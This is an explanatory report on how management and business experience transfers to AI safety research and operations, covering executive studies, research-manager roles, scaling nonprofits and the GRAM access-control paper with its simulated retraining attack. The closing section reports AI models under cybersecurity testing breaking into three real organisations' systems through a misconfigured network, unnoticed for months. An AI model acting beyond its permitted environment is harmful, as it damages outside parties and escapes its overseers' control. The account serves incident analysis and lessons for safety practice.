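Former General Electric executives offer a more direct test, because GE was famous for training managers and other companies competed to hire them. Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria of Harvard followed 20 of these executives who left to lead other companies between 1989 and 2001. Investors expected their skill to transfer. According to the trade magazine Workforce, 17 of the 20 appointments immediately raised the new company's share price, and the average gain in market value was $1.1 billion.

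Later results varied widely. *Proof That the Right Leader Matters* (2012), a post by an executive search consultant, reports that the best of these executives beat the returns expected for a company of that industry, size and volatility by more than 60% a year, while the worst fell short by 30% a year. The consultancy BTS reports that the executives beat expectations by an average of 14.1% a year when their experience at GE, such as cutting costs or expanding a business, matched what the new company needed.

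Groysberg and his colleagues concluded that general management skill was only one of five things an executive might bring to a new company. The others were experience with a particular strategic problem, knowledge of the industry, working relationships with colleagues, and familiarity with one company's systems and culture. Even that familiarity could help if the new company worked in a similar way to the old one.

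A manager who knows how to run a review can still struggle at a new company if the method depends on habits that colleagues there don't have. Matt Espe had spent 22 years at GE before he took over IKON Office Solutions, a distributor of photocopiers. Fortune's *Get Me a CEO from GE!* (2005) describes how he called his managers together for a routine review and couldn't get a clear picture of the business from any of them. Managers at GE learned to bring bad news to the meeting and argue about it, but Espe felt that IKON's managers were trying to hide it.

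The study covers only twenty executives, and share prices depend on much besides the chief executive. It is also easier to say that someone's experience matched a company's needs once the results are known. The study therefore supports the conclusion that an impressive employer on a CV is an unreliable guide more strongly than it supports an exact estimate of the return to a good match.

Research on founders is similarly mixed. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), Azoulay, Jones and colleagues linked American administrative records on firms, workers and owners. They found that founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of new companies were 45 on average when they started, and the pattern was much the same in high-technology sectors. This is encouraging for people in mid-career, but founders with experience in the specific industry were also much more likely to succeed. Part of that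 advantage may come from customers and contacts rather than skill, but a 45-year-old who leaves logistics to found an AI safety organisation would still lack the industry experience.

Lazear and colleagues cite Amanda Goodall's research on university leaders. Goodall goes further than they do, arguing that organisations of experts do better under leaders who are experts in the core work, such as distinguished scholars in research universities and doctors in hospitals. One plausible reason is that a leader who has done research can tell a promising proposal from a merely fashionable one, knows what conditions researchers need, and can more easily recruit good ones. Another is that researchers may more readily accept an unwelcome decision from someone whose work they respect.

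Universities don't choose their presidents at random, and a university that is already improving can attract a more eminent scholar to lead it. Comparisons between universities may therefore exaggerate how much the leader contributes.

### Two readings of the evidence

The optimistic reading of this evidence is that a capable manager brings something valuable to almost any organisation and can learn the rest. The Indian plants improved when they adopted practices common in well-run companies, and better supervisors got more from their teams. The more cautious reading is that managers can lose some of their effectiveness when they move. GE's executives did well or badly depending on how well they fit the new company, founders did better in industries they knew, and an outsider in charge of experts may not recognise good work.

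These readings are mostly about different jobs, so they conflict less than they seem to. In India, the consultants added management methods to textile firms whose owners and managers already knew the trade, without replacing the directors. The GE executives took charge of whole companies. Like university presidents and founders, they had to decide what the organisation should do as well as how to do it. The research therefore supports having an outsider work alongside an expert leader more than having an outsider replace one, though no experiment here compared the two directly.

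### A small research organisation with no revenue

A grant-funded research nonprofit differs from all of these companies in what its managers can observe. The textile plants could count defects and the service company could time each transaction, so a manager who introduced a bad practice would see the numbers get worse. At the nonprofit, the value of a paper may remain unclear for years. A funder's decision to renew a grant comes slowly and reflects the funder's opinion of the work, which may be wrong.

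Without such numbers, a manager has to judge the research or trust someone who can. Counting papers is a poor substitute, because researchers can produce more papers by choosing easier questions. Knowledge of the core work is therefore more valuable than in a textile mill, which strengthens the argument for expert leaders. People in the field disagree about how much of that knowledge a research manager needs.

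Other parts of the same organisation are easier to measure. A chief operating officer can see how long it takes to pay an invoice, close the monthly accounts or fill a vacancy, and how many staff leave each year. The evidence from India applies best here, because a failing practice will show up fairly quickly in these figures. A manager who doesn't know the research can also improve how meetings run and how responsibilities are divided, though the benefit is harder to measure.

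Researchers also need a different kind of supervision. The bosses at the service company mainly taught and motivated people, and seldom decided what anyone should work on. Lazear and colleagues mention academia as one of the few industries where the relationship with the boss may matter less, because the structure is flat and workers have much authority over what they do. A research nonprofit is probably similar, and if so, an excellent supervisor will raise researchers' output by less than the service company's figures imply.

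One good manager can change a 40-person organisation within months, which would be hard in a corporation. But the Indian firms often dropped management practices when managers left or directors had no time, and a small nonprofit with one operations manager and an overworked director runs the same risk.

### Comparing tasks: an example

A candidate or an employer can apply the German method to a particular job. The German surveys have no entry for a chief operating officer in a 40-person research nonprofit, so the figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation. They give the percentage of working time that four people spend on each of eight tasks. The first consultant moves between client projects, the second has spent years running one of the firm's offices, and the programme director has run a large training scheme in another field.

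| Task | Chief operating officer | Project consultant | Consultant who runs an office | Programme director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing and coaching staff | 20 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Hiring and pay | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Budgets and accounts | 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Legal, IT and office systems | 15 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Analysing problems and advising leaders | 10 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Planning and running projects | 10 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
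| Dealing with clients or funders | 5 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Judging research plans | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Distance from the chief operating officer** | – | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

For the project consultant, the products of the two figures in each row add up to 1,050. The squares of the chief operating officer's figures add up to 1,400, and those of the consultant's add up to 2,550. The square root of 1,400 × 2,550 is about 1,889. Dividing 1,050 by 1,889 gives 0.56, and subtracting that from 1 gives a distance of 0.44.

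The programme director's experience is much more relevant to the job than that of the project consultant, who has spent most of the week on analysis and clients and has never had to keep an office running. But a consultant who has run an office has experience just as relevant as the programme director's. Employers would overlook this difference between consultants if they rejected them as a group, or hired them as a group because they are clever and work hard.

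The result also depends heavily on the last task in the table. If the chief operating officer spends 30% of their time helping to choose the organisation's research, and proportionally less on the other tasks, the distance for both the programme director and the office-running consultant rises from 0.18 to 0.42. If the chief operating officer leaves research plans entirely to a research director, the distance falls to 0.15. An outsider could therefore be a sensible hire at one nonprofit but not at another advertising the same title.

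MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* argues that whether a star performer can move successfully between companies depends on the position as well as the person, because some jobs require more company-specific knowledge than others. An employer can therefore make a job easier for an outsider by changing its duties.

These distances shouldn't be compared with the German average of 0.24, because they are based on different tasks and on hours rather than workers. The formula also gives every hour equal weight, whatever the task. A chief operating officer who spends two hours a month on research plans might do more damage in those hours than in all the rest, for example by cutting the best project's budget. Before relying on these distances, an employer should ask which tasks a newcomer could do badly without anyone noticing.

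## Doing and managing research

None of the outsiders in the last example had ever judged a research plan. Alignment researchers do so constantly, and they also need skills in machine-learning engineering and experimental design. Most business careers teach little of this. Managing researchers requires less of these skills, but people in the field disagree about how much less.

### What alignment research demands

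Machine-learning engineering means writing and running the code that trains, alters and tests models. A mid-career software engineer already has much of this skill, whereas a sales director usually has none. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast *Into AI Safety* that people can pick up good operations skills by joining a well-run team, but technical skills are harder to learn on the job.

Some technical jobs call for long industry experience. In its late-2025 interviews, MATS distinguished researchers at the large AI companies from the engineers who build safety measures into products. Those engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, which usually requires years of practice on large software systems. The companies rely heavily on their existing engineers to fill these posts, so even a good engineer from outside may find it hard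 to get one.

Experimental design includes choosing a test that could prove the researcher wrong. Suppose a team tries to remove knowledge of viruses from a model, and the model then fails a virology exam. The knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the model but no longer appear in its answers. To find out, the team can train the model briefly on virology texts. If its scores recover almost at once, the knowledge was probably still there. A marketing manager who has compared two versions of a web page knows why a control group matters, but measuring a model's knowledge is harder than counting sales.

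Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions, scope projects sensibly and decide what to do next without constant guidance. MATS calls it perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive. Kidd thinks people acquire it mainly by repeatedly forming hypotheses, testing them and learning which of their hunches were right. He has read a lot about how to teach it and found no solid method.

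Product managers and investors develop a similar judgement about which projects to drop. But they learned it from customers and prices, and it may not help them predict whether an experiment on a model will be informative. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gives applicants to his training programme a research task of about ten hours, and Kidd reports that they come up with original hypotheses while doing it. Someone with a well-paid job could test their judgement on a project of that size over two weekends before resigning.

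### Business as the subject of research

Some governance research is partly about how businesses work. Researchers who study how AI companies govern themselves want to know who can delay a launch, what the directors hear before they approve it, and whether bonuses reward speed. A person who has written board papers knows how easily a serious risk gets reduced to one line in a summary. Safety culture, meaning what staff actually do when they notice a danger, raises similar questions. At IKON, Matt Espe suspected his managers of hiding bad news during a routine review, and a researcher who read only the company's written procedures would probably have missed this.

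The economics of computing power matter because a company may reject a safety measure that costs too much to run. MATS lists this among the subjects that researchers would benefit from knowing better. A finance director can ask how many customers would use a restricted version of a model and whether their fees would cover the cost of running it separately.

People who have managed quality control can help design evaluation programmes. A company has to decide when to test a model, who sees the results, and which result would stop a release. If nobody settles the last question in advance, managers under pressure to launch can explain away almost any result.

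Business experience is more useful for raising research questions than for answering them. A former executive has seen only a handful of companies, which may be unusual, and may have to keep what they learned at some of them confidential. Someone on the project also has to understand the technical side, because a well-organised evaluation programme achieves little if its tests are weak. An experienced manager will probably contribute most as one of several authors.

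### A consultancy that does alignment research

A business can also contribute to technical research by employing researchers. Judd Rosenblatt founded AE Studio in 2016 as a software consultancy. According to *AE and AI Alignment*, the company put its proceeds into research on brain-computer interfaces before it turned to AI. In its alignment agenda of December 2023, AE Studio argued that the strategic, technical and operational skills behind its consultancy would carry over to alignment work, and it asked established researchers for criticism. It planned to try many neglected ideas, each with a small chance of success.

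AE Studio's job advertisement *Alignment Scientist Engineer* lists 160 people at the company, 25 of them in research. An outside catalogue, Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, puts the alignment work at 15 full-time equivalents. The advertisement describes a division of labour that AE Studio first used with clients. An outside researcher brings an idea and talks to the team once a week, while AE Studio hires and manages the staff and runs the work.

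80,000 Hours reports that AE Studio's commercial work pays for its research, but AE Studio now describes the research team as grant-funded. Both can be true, because the company passes its own money through a nonprofit that also has other donors.

In an early project, *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to represent themselves and others more similarly, and used a scenario designed to test for deception. The company's contribution is clearer in a later paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which starts from a partly commercial problem. A vaccine laboratory needs a model that knows virology, but the same knowledge could help somebody make a weapon. A developer could train separate models on different data for different customers, but this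 would cost too much for the largest models.

Their cheaper method, called GRAM, works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers add small removable modules throughout the model, one for each sensitive subject.
2. When they train on general text, they always update the shared part of the model. Sometimes they also switch on a random module, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
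3. When they train on virology text, they always update the virology module, but they update the shared part only some of the time. In the main experiment this was half the time.
4. To serve a customer who shouldn't have virology, the developer removes that module.

Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. They measured the error each model made in predicting text on a subject, then calculated:

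compute ratio = (training steps the ordinary model needed to reach this error) / (training steps the ordinary model needed to reach its own final error)

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as an ordinary model, and 0.5 means it is as good as the ordinary model was halfway through training. In a test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the special topics the researchers kept, compared with 0.96 for separately trained models. On one topic they removed, GRAM scored 0.61 and the separate models scored 0.65.

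GRAM also matched separate training in a more realistic test on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The researchers then simulated an attack by retraining each model on a small sample of the removed material. A model that had "unlearned" a subject after ordinary training recovered nearly all of it. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as separate training did.

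The largest model had 5 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. An attacker with much more data could probably recover some of the knowledge. LoRA, an existing technique that attaches small add-ons to a trained model, did about as well as GRAM in the main tests, but GRAM did better when several modules were on at once and when half of the training data had no subject labels.

The paper was a spotlight at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, according to AE Studio's page about it, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Anthropic, which provided computing power and two of the eleven authors, published the work on its research blog, but called the results preliminary and wasn't sure it would ever use GRAM in a product. According to AE Studio's newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described the method as promising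 for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

One reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves. Roland and colleagues answered that the developer of a closed model could watch for users who feed it large amounts of virology, and that working out the missing knowledge would at least take more computing power. But developers can't monitor open-weight models, which are the ones Amodei had in mind.

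Eight of the authors work at AE Studio, including the three joint first authors. Some of the central idea came from outside the company, because Alex Cloud, one of the Anthropic authors, had led earlier work on directing updates to chosen parts of a model. The paper is good evidence that a consultancy can assemble and run a team that does respected technical research, but not that a management consultant could join the team as a researcher. AE Studio's advertisement asks for research experience and strong programming skills. One success also doesn't show how many of the company's other ideas failed.

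### What a research manager does

Research managers similarly relieve individual researchers of much of the work around their research. In a fellowship, a mentor usually provides the scientific direction and the manager helps with the rest. Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman described this arrangement at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, in 2023. Cameron Holmes's *About my Job* describes his work as a research manager at MATS in London in 2025.

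The manager begins by scoping the project, asking what success would look like, who should be involved, when the work has to end, and how it would reduce harm (its "theory of change"). ERA's managers found that writing down the theory of change helped when a project changed course, because the fellow could see which assumption had been wrong and where to start again.

After that, the manager and researcher meet every week to review progress and agree on goals for the next week. These meetings help catch plans that are too optimistic. Räuker and Futerman give the example of a fellow who expects to use code from a software library, then finds that the library doesn't have it.

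Between meetings, the manager removes obstacles, for example by arranging computing time, sorting out an expense claim, or helping the researcher decide what to ask a busy mentor.

The manager also gives feedback on plans and drafts. Holmes had to make a conscious effort to disagree with the researchers he supported. He warns that too much encouragement and too little criticism early in a project can lead to uninformative experiments. Managers can also interfere too much. One researcher in London described a manager who required written goals every morning, a report every evening and slides for the weekly meeting, which annoyed the team.

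Towards the end, the manager reviews the finished paper or report and helps the researcher to find a job or a grant, with introductions, comments on applications and practice interviews. ERA's managers estimated how long they spent on each fellow:

| Work | Time per fellow |
|---|---|
| Scoping before the fellowship | 2–5 hours in total |
| Weekly meeting and preparation | 1.5 hours a week |
| Feedback on drafts, emails and code | 0–0.5 hours a week, plus 1–2 hours at the end |
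| Discussing ideas and careers | 0–1 hour a week |
| Informal conversation and messages | 0–1.5 hours a week |

The weekly items add up to between 1.5 and 4.5 hours per fellow, so a manager with six fellows would spend between 9 and 27 hours a week on them. Holmes's figures for MATS come to about 1.5 hours per fellow. *Research Manager, AI Governance* advertises a part-time post at a London fellowship, in which one person guides 8 to 14 fellows. Even at 1.5 hours each, that would take 12 to 21 hours a week.

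### The supervision bottleneck

In late 2025, MATS found a shortage of senior supervisors. Money alone doesn't solve it, because a senior researcher can guide only a few people well. Organisations respond by hiring people who need very little supervision. To find them, organisations rely more on having worked with a candidate, or on recommendations from researchers they trust, than on interviews or even publications.

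A research manager could ease the problem by saving the senior researcher's time. Suppose a senior researcher has eight hours a week for supervision and each junior needs two. She can supervise four juniors. If a manager takes over half of the work, each junior needs only one hour of her time, and she can supervise eight. In general:

number of juniors = H / (h × (1 − s))

Here *H* is the time she has for supervision, *h* is the time each junior needs, and *s* is the share the manager takes over.

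The benefit shrinks quickly if the manager saves the supervisor less time. If the manager can take over only a quarter of the supervisor's work, she can supervise five juniors. If the manager takes over half, but the supervisor spends 15 minutes a week per junior briefing the manager, she can supervise six. If the manager only provides help that nobody gave before, such as practice interviews, the juniors may do better, but the supervisor can still supervise only four.

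Research managers at MATS may not save mentors much time, because by default mentors meet each fellow for half an hour a week and talk only about the research. The main benefit may be that fellows get more done.

When MATS asked its fellows, they estimated on average that research management helped them get 18% more done. Daniel Filan, then a senior research manager at MATS, calculated that a manager with about six fellows therefore adds roughly as much as one extra fellow (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). He thought it plausible but not obvious that the figures should be taken at face value. Fellows can't easily tell what they would have done without a manager, and they may be generous towards someone who helped them. MATS could get a better estimate by giving randomly chosen fellows extra management time, then having reviewers grade the work without knowing which fellows received it.

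### How much research a manager needs to know

Before joining MATS, Holmes spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. He found that asking fellows about their priorities, collaborators and doubts could help even when he knew a project only in outline. Another MATS research manager wrote after six months in the job that the desire to help people seems innate, but that a newcomer can learn project management and AI safety. MATS's *Research Manager* advertisement invites applications from product and project managers in technical industries. 80,000 Hours says that research managers typically need some knowledge of the research, but less than the researchers have.

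In a recruiting post, Filan and two other current or former MATS managers wrote that being friendly and supportive isn't enough without a technical background. They think a manager needs research experience to give useful feedback. Kidd compares the job to that of a technical programme manager at a software company, who will struggle if they can't code. He says that most of MATS's research managers have some academic experience and only a few have been product managers. One research manager listed by MATS has a doctorate in reinforcement learning and 18 years of experience as a software developer. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which runs fellowships, requires research experience in its advertisement for an AI safety research manager.

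Holmes's career supports hiring outsiders who are technically minded and keep learning, but not outsiders with no technical background. He has a background in aerospace engineering and now manages research in the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute. When he divided 15 points among his strengths as a research manager, he gave four to research supervision and six to managing people. He also advises would-be managers to understand the research landscape and keep up with it. A Cameron Holmes, probably the same person, co-wrote an interpretability paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025).

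ERA's fellows also disagreed about how much their manager's knowledge of the subject mattered. Some said it had shaped their project, while others needed it less. Most found their mentor considerably more useful than their manager on the content of the research, and a manager's value seemed to depend partly on how available the mentor was. This suggests that a manager needs to know more when the mentor is absent. If the mentor is attentive, a manager from business could probably handle weekly goals, obstacles and job applications. Otherwise, the manager has to judge the scope of the project and criticise the experiments, and mistakes may go unnoticed for months. Before accepting such a job, a candidate should ask how many hours a week the mentors spend with each researcher.

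### What automation changes

AI tools are changing which parts of research people need to do. In MATS's interviews, some teams at the leading AI companies said that their way of working had completely changed in three years and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole software features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones because they noticed and corrected poor design. Junior engineers often accepted bad code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and expected research taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important.

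This could reduce or change the work of research managers. If organisations hire fewer juniors, there will be fewer people to coach. A senior researcher may instead spend those eight hours a week checking what agents have produced, and a manager who can't tell a sound result from a flawed one can't do half of that checking for them. But projects that involve several organisations will still need someone to coordinate the people.

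Directing agents, like managing people, requires a clear description of the task, a standard for finished work and checks along the way, which good managers have practised for years. But agents don't need encouragement or career advice, and they have no facial expressions to show a manager that a project is in trouble. In MATS's interviews, the people who used agents well were experienced engineers. The interviews didn't compare them with experienced managers, and the tools have improved since late 2025, so this is only weak evidence about how managers would do. A direct test would give the same agents and research question to managers from business and to researchers who have never managed anyone, then have reviewers grade the results without knowing who produced them.

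Automation may also make it easier for people from business to do research themselves. One MATS research manager, who dislikes programming, thought that coding agents were almost good enough to do the programming and might one day make it possible to do research that way. If so, machine-learning engineering would be less of a barrier for newcomers, though they would still need to choose a question worth asking and recognise when an experiment had failed to answer it.

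## Running and scaling an organisation

For most people from business, running a research organisation is closer to their old job than doing research would be. Familiar job titles can be misleading, though, because a chief operating officer at a nonprofit with 12 staff may work on strategy and book a venue on the same day.

### Three senior jobs

A chief operating officer helps make the main strategic decisions, then builds what the organisation needs to carry them out. According to 80,000 Hours, this usually includes the management structure, pay, hiring procedures and team culture. One expert compared the job to strategy consulting, because both involve working out how an organisation functions and what to improve. Unlike a consultant, a chief operating officer stays to make the changes, which the experiment in Indian textile plants suggests is important.

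A chief of staff's work depends on the leader. Some chiefs of staff attend most of the leader's meetings, manage the leader's inbox and help with whatever comes up. Others take over one part of the leader's work, such as a hiring round, public communications or the management of several employees. Both kinds have to learn how the leader would make a decision, so that they can eventually make it alone. A former deputy to a chief executive has practised this, but in AI safety they also have to learn what the leader believes about AI.

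A recruiting lead finds promising people before there is a vacancy, works out hiring criteria with the staff, and manages each hiring round. 80,000 Hours thinks this job requires especially good knowledge of the organisation's work, because the recruiter has to notice when an impressive candidate would be a poor fit. Recruiters in the field also refer their runners-up to other organisations. This makes sense if the organisations share a goal, though a corporate recruiter might see it as helping competitors.

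### From 10 staff to 100

80,000 Hours suggests that a top candidate might have led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100. These are different kinds of experience, because communication gets harder as the number of pairs of colleagues grows, from 45 at 10 staff to 435 at 30 and 4,950 at 100. Ten people can all hear about a decision over lunch, but an organisation of 100 needs a more deliberate way to share it.

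An organisation also needs more managers as it grows. If nobody manages more than seven people, an organisation of 10 needs one manager besides the director, and an organisation of 30 needs four. An organisation of 100 needs 14, more than the director can manage directly.

In an organisation with 10 staff, the head of operations does much of the work personally, including leading hiring rounds and running events. Payroll and taxes almost always go to other staff or an outside firm. Senior people may still have to do some administration, which can be a shock to someone used to having an assistant.

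When an organisation has 30 staff, much of the work is probably helping new managers. One participant in the study of eight accounts from spring 2026 described researchers who had become managers out of a sense of duty and were learning the job from outside courses and AI tools. A chief operating officer with business experience can teach such managers to set goals, give criticism and deal with poor performance. The organisation also needs a consistent pay policy by this stage, before staff discover large pay gaps between similar jobs.

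In an organisation with 100 staff, the chief operating officer mostly manages the people who run finance, recruiting and other functions. 80,000 Hours gives a staff handbook and a system for handling requests as examples of tools that work as well for 1,000 questions as for 10. Someone from a large company may be tempted to build such systems too early, for example by introducing a form for ordering keyboards when the staff are ten people in the same room.

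Some organisations will go through these stages very quickly. 80,000 Hours knows of a nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. If filling each of the 40 new posts takes 50 hours of reading applications, interviewing and marking sample tasks, hiring will take 2,000 hours of staff time, more than most people work in a year. By the end, at least half of the staff will have been there for less than 12 months, and many of them will need help from colleagues who are already busy.

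### Testing the line between hard and soft operations

The table applies employers' distinction between hard and soft operations to seven common functions. It draws on examples from 80,000 Hours, but the ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured how much knowledge each function requires.

| Function | Knowledge of AI safety needed | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Almost none | Hardly anywhere |
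| Contracts | Little for office leases, more for research and testing | Deciding what a supplier must check |
| Budgeting | Little for bookkeeping, a lot for planning | Deciding how fast to spend and on what |
| Events | Little for venues, a lot for the programme | Choosing the guests and topics |
| Hiring | Some for specialist posts, a lot for senior ones | Judging a candidate's understanding of the work |
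| Goal-setting | A lot | Deciding what counts as progress |
| Partnerships | A lot | Choosing partners and foreseeing disagreements |

Payroll is the clearest example of hard operations, and organisations' willingness to outsource it supports the distinction. 80,000 Hours also reports that employers typically ask for less knowledge of AI safety for roles with well-defined duties, such as building IT or HR systems.

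Most other functions combine the two kinds of work. A finance manager can record last year's spending without knowing anything about AI, but a plan for the next three years depends on what the organisation expects AI to be able to do by then. The two fieldbuilding organisations that launched a residency for generalists classify human resources as hard and talent management as soft, but in a small nonprofit one person often does both.

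Security is also hard to classify, because it requires both general experience and knowledge of the organisation's work. METR (2026) reported two attacks by outsiders. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others tried to get internal data through a part of METR's systems that staff had accidentally left open to the internet. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both attacks as near-misses and increased its spending on security. An experienced security manager could have dealt with much of this without studying AI safety. But they would have to understand what METR does and who might want to steal its information to decide which information most needs protection.

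The two fieldbuilding organisations list senior operations staff with expertise in areas such as cybersecurity among the hardest people to find. If these jobs require only professional skill, employers should be able to recruit from a much larger labour market. Low pay could be the obstacle, or the jobs may require more knowledge of the field than the term "hard operations" implies.

Experience in hard operations can also be difficult to transfer for reasons unrelated to AI. One of the two researchers behind the study of eight accounts had successfully run operations and finance at small companies in former Soviet countries, but found that this experience didn't carry over directly to nonprofits in Europe or the United States. An accountant moving between countries has to learn new tax and employment rules, and one moving from a company to a charity has to learn how to account for grants.

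A reader of the study raised the issue of promotion. An accountant may be happy to remain an accountant, but an outsider hired for a broader post will probably expect to be promoted, and may reach a job that requires strategic judgement they don't have. This could explain why employers want knowledge of AI safety even for jobs that don't yet require it. But it is a weak reason to reject a good candidate, since the organisation could assess that knowledge when considering them for promotion.

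The distinction is therefore more useful for tasks than for whole jobs. An applicant for an operations job could ask which decisions they would make alone in the first six months. If the answer includes choosing speakers, partners or research to fund, they will need to know the field well.

### When an operator's post pays for itself

Suppose that an operator saves each colleague an hour and a half a week by arranging travel, dealing with expense claims and answering routine questions. The figure is invented for illustration. With 40 colleagues, the saving is 60 hours a week, equal to one and a half full-time posts of 40 hours each. The operator takes up one post, so the organisation gains half a post overall. The operator's own time is covered when:

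number of colleagues = operator's weekly hours / hours saved per colleague = 40 / 1.5 ≈ 27

The organisation needs 80 colleagues to break even if the operator saves each of them half an hour, and 14 if the saving is three hours.

The calculation counts everyone's time as equally valuable, so it may understate how useful an operator is to a small organisation. For example, in an organisation with a director and nine researchers, an operator working 40 hours a week might save the director 15 hours and each researcher one hour, a total of 24 hours. But if an hour of the director's time is worth 2.1 times as much as an hour of anyone else's, the saving is worth 40.5 hours (9 + 15 × 2.1), slightly more than the operator works. The organisation could also hire someone part-time.

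Operators can also take up their colleagues' time. If new forms and meetings take each colleague 20 minutes a week, the saving falls from 90 minutes to 70, and the break-even point rises from 27 colleagues to 35. The calculation also assumes that people put the time they save to good use and that one operator can help any number of colleagues equally well, neither of which will be entirely true.

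Counting the hours an operator saves leaves out the problems they prevent. Someone who stops the organisation from missing a tax deadline or signing a bad contract may justify a year's salary without saving anyone an hour. These benefits are hard to estimate because nobody knows what would otherwise have gone wrong. An organisation could at least measure the time saved by asking staff to record their administrative work for two weeks before it hires an operator, and again six months later.

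### Missing records and measures of success

One participant in the study of eight accounts suggested that organisations lacked systems as well as people, with few written procedures, poor handovers when staff left, and no good way to store what they had learned or measure their success. Several other participants described problems that fit this view. One had worked at a six-year-old organisation with no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to contact a chain of former staff to work out its history.

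People with business experience know how to prevent much of the knowledge loss that happens when decisions go unrecorded or staff leave. A decision log can be a single document that records the date of each decision, the options, the choice and the reason for it. A new operations manager could start one in the first month by interviewing colleagues about past decisions, which would also teach them a lot about the field. When somebody is leaving, the manager can ask them to write down their regular tasks and contacts, and arrange for the replacement to start before they go.

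Colleagues may not welcome these changes. One participant met a lot of resistance when they ran informal training on managing people, standard procedures and ways to track an organisation's health, though they thought the potential value was high. Another described operations staff who had no background in operations, approached decisions as researchers would, and needed their work corrected. The study could not determine whether organisations lacked good systems because they had too few experienced people, or struggled to keep experienced people because they had no systems.

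Measuring success is harder than keeping records. One participant, who was used to tracking revenue and product performance, found no equivalent measures and was still helping develop them. In a company, revenue shows that customers want the product enough to pay for it, and each sale usually helps pay for the next. In a nonprofit that runs free courses, every extra student costs money, and a course's popularity is weak evidence that it reduces harm from AI.

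For example, suppose that a nonprofit can run one of two training programmes (again with invented figures):

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 40 |
| Total cost | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost per participant | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Extra people who find useful work in the field | 10 | 12 |
| Cost per extra person | $50,000 | about $33,000 |

A manager who looked at growth and unit costs would choose Programme A, although Programme B achieves more for less money. "Extra" means people who wouldn't have found such work without the programme, but nobody can observe that directly. The nonprofit could follow up applicants it narrowly rejected to see how many found similar work anyway. It would still have to judge whether the work was useful.

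Fundraising can mislead a former business manager. A large grant feels like a large sale, but the funder isn't the person the programme is supposed to help. Grants also come with conditions. A nonprofit with $2 million in the bank may be unable to pay its rent if donors gave all of it for one research project.

These differences may explain why one participant considered nonprofit experience the strongest hiring signal for operations, ahead of both AI safety experience and general professional experience. The participant valued familiarity with legal obligations and funding cycles. This is one person's opinion, though that person had done more hiring than anyone else in the study. 80,000 Hours recommends experience at fast-growing start-ups as well as nonprofits, and values senior experience in consulting, technology and recruiting. A company finance director could gain some nonprofit experience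 by serving as treasurer of a local charity for a year.

### The misconfigured safety tests of 2026

Poor operations can harm people outside an organisation as well as waste its staff's time. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations while being tested on hacking. Anthropic had intended them to attack fictional companies inside a closed network built by a contractor, Irregular, but the network was connected to the internet. In the most serious case, a model reached a database and several hundred rows of one organisation's data.

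Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests. Neither company had properly checked the connections beforehand, and nobody was monitoring these tests closely enough to stop them.

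Time pressure may have contributed. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations. Its engineers had also given one fictional company a name that matched a real web address, and their background check missed this.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident. It stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found the three cases by the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular and two of the three victims, neither of which had noticed anything, but it had not yet managed to reach the third. Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months, and said it saw no sign that the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

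The review's first search missed some records, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. They revealed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a much wider search of about 481 million records then found no other cases as serious. A complete list of the tests, with the supplier and network settings for each, might have made the first search more reliable.

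Anthropic had been working hard on security for months, and in April it began a company-wide effort. As part of this, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its usual job. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside companies. It had relied largely on one layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment, and when that failed, nothing else stopped the models.

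The same post describes a similar problem with the tasks that Anthropic uses to train its models. By spring, staff were producing tasks faster than the company could check them, a problem that a factory manager would recognise. Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month, found problems with more than 10% of the tasks in use, and required staff to fix and recertify those before using them again. Some human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms.

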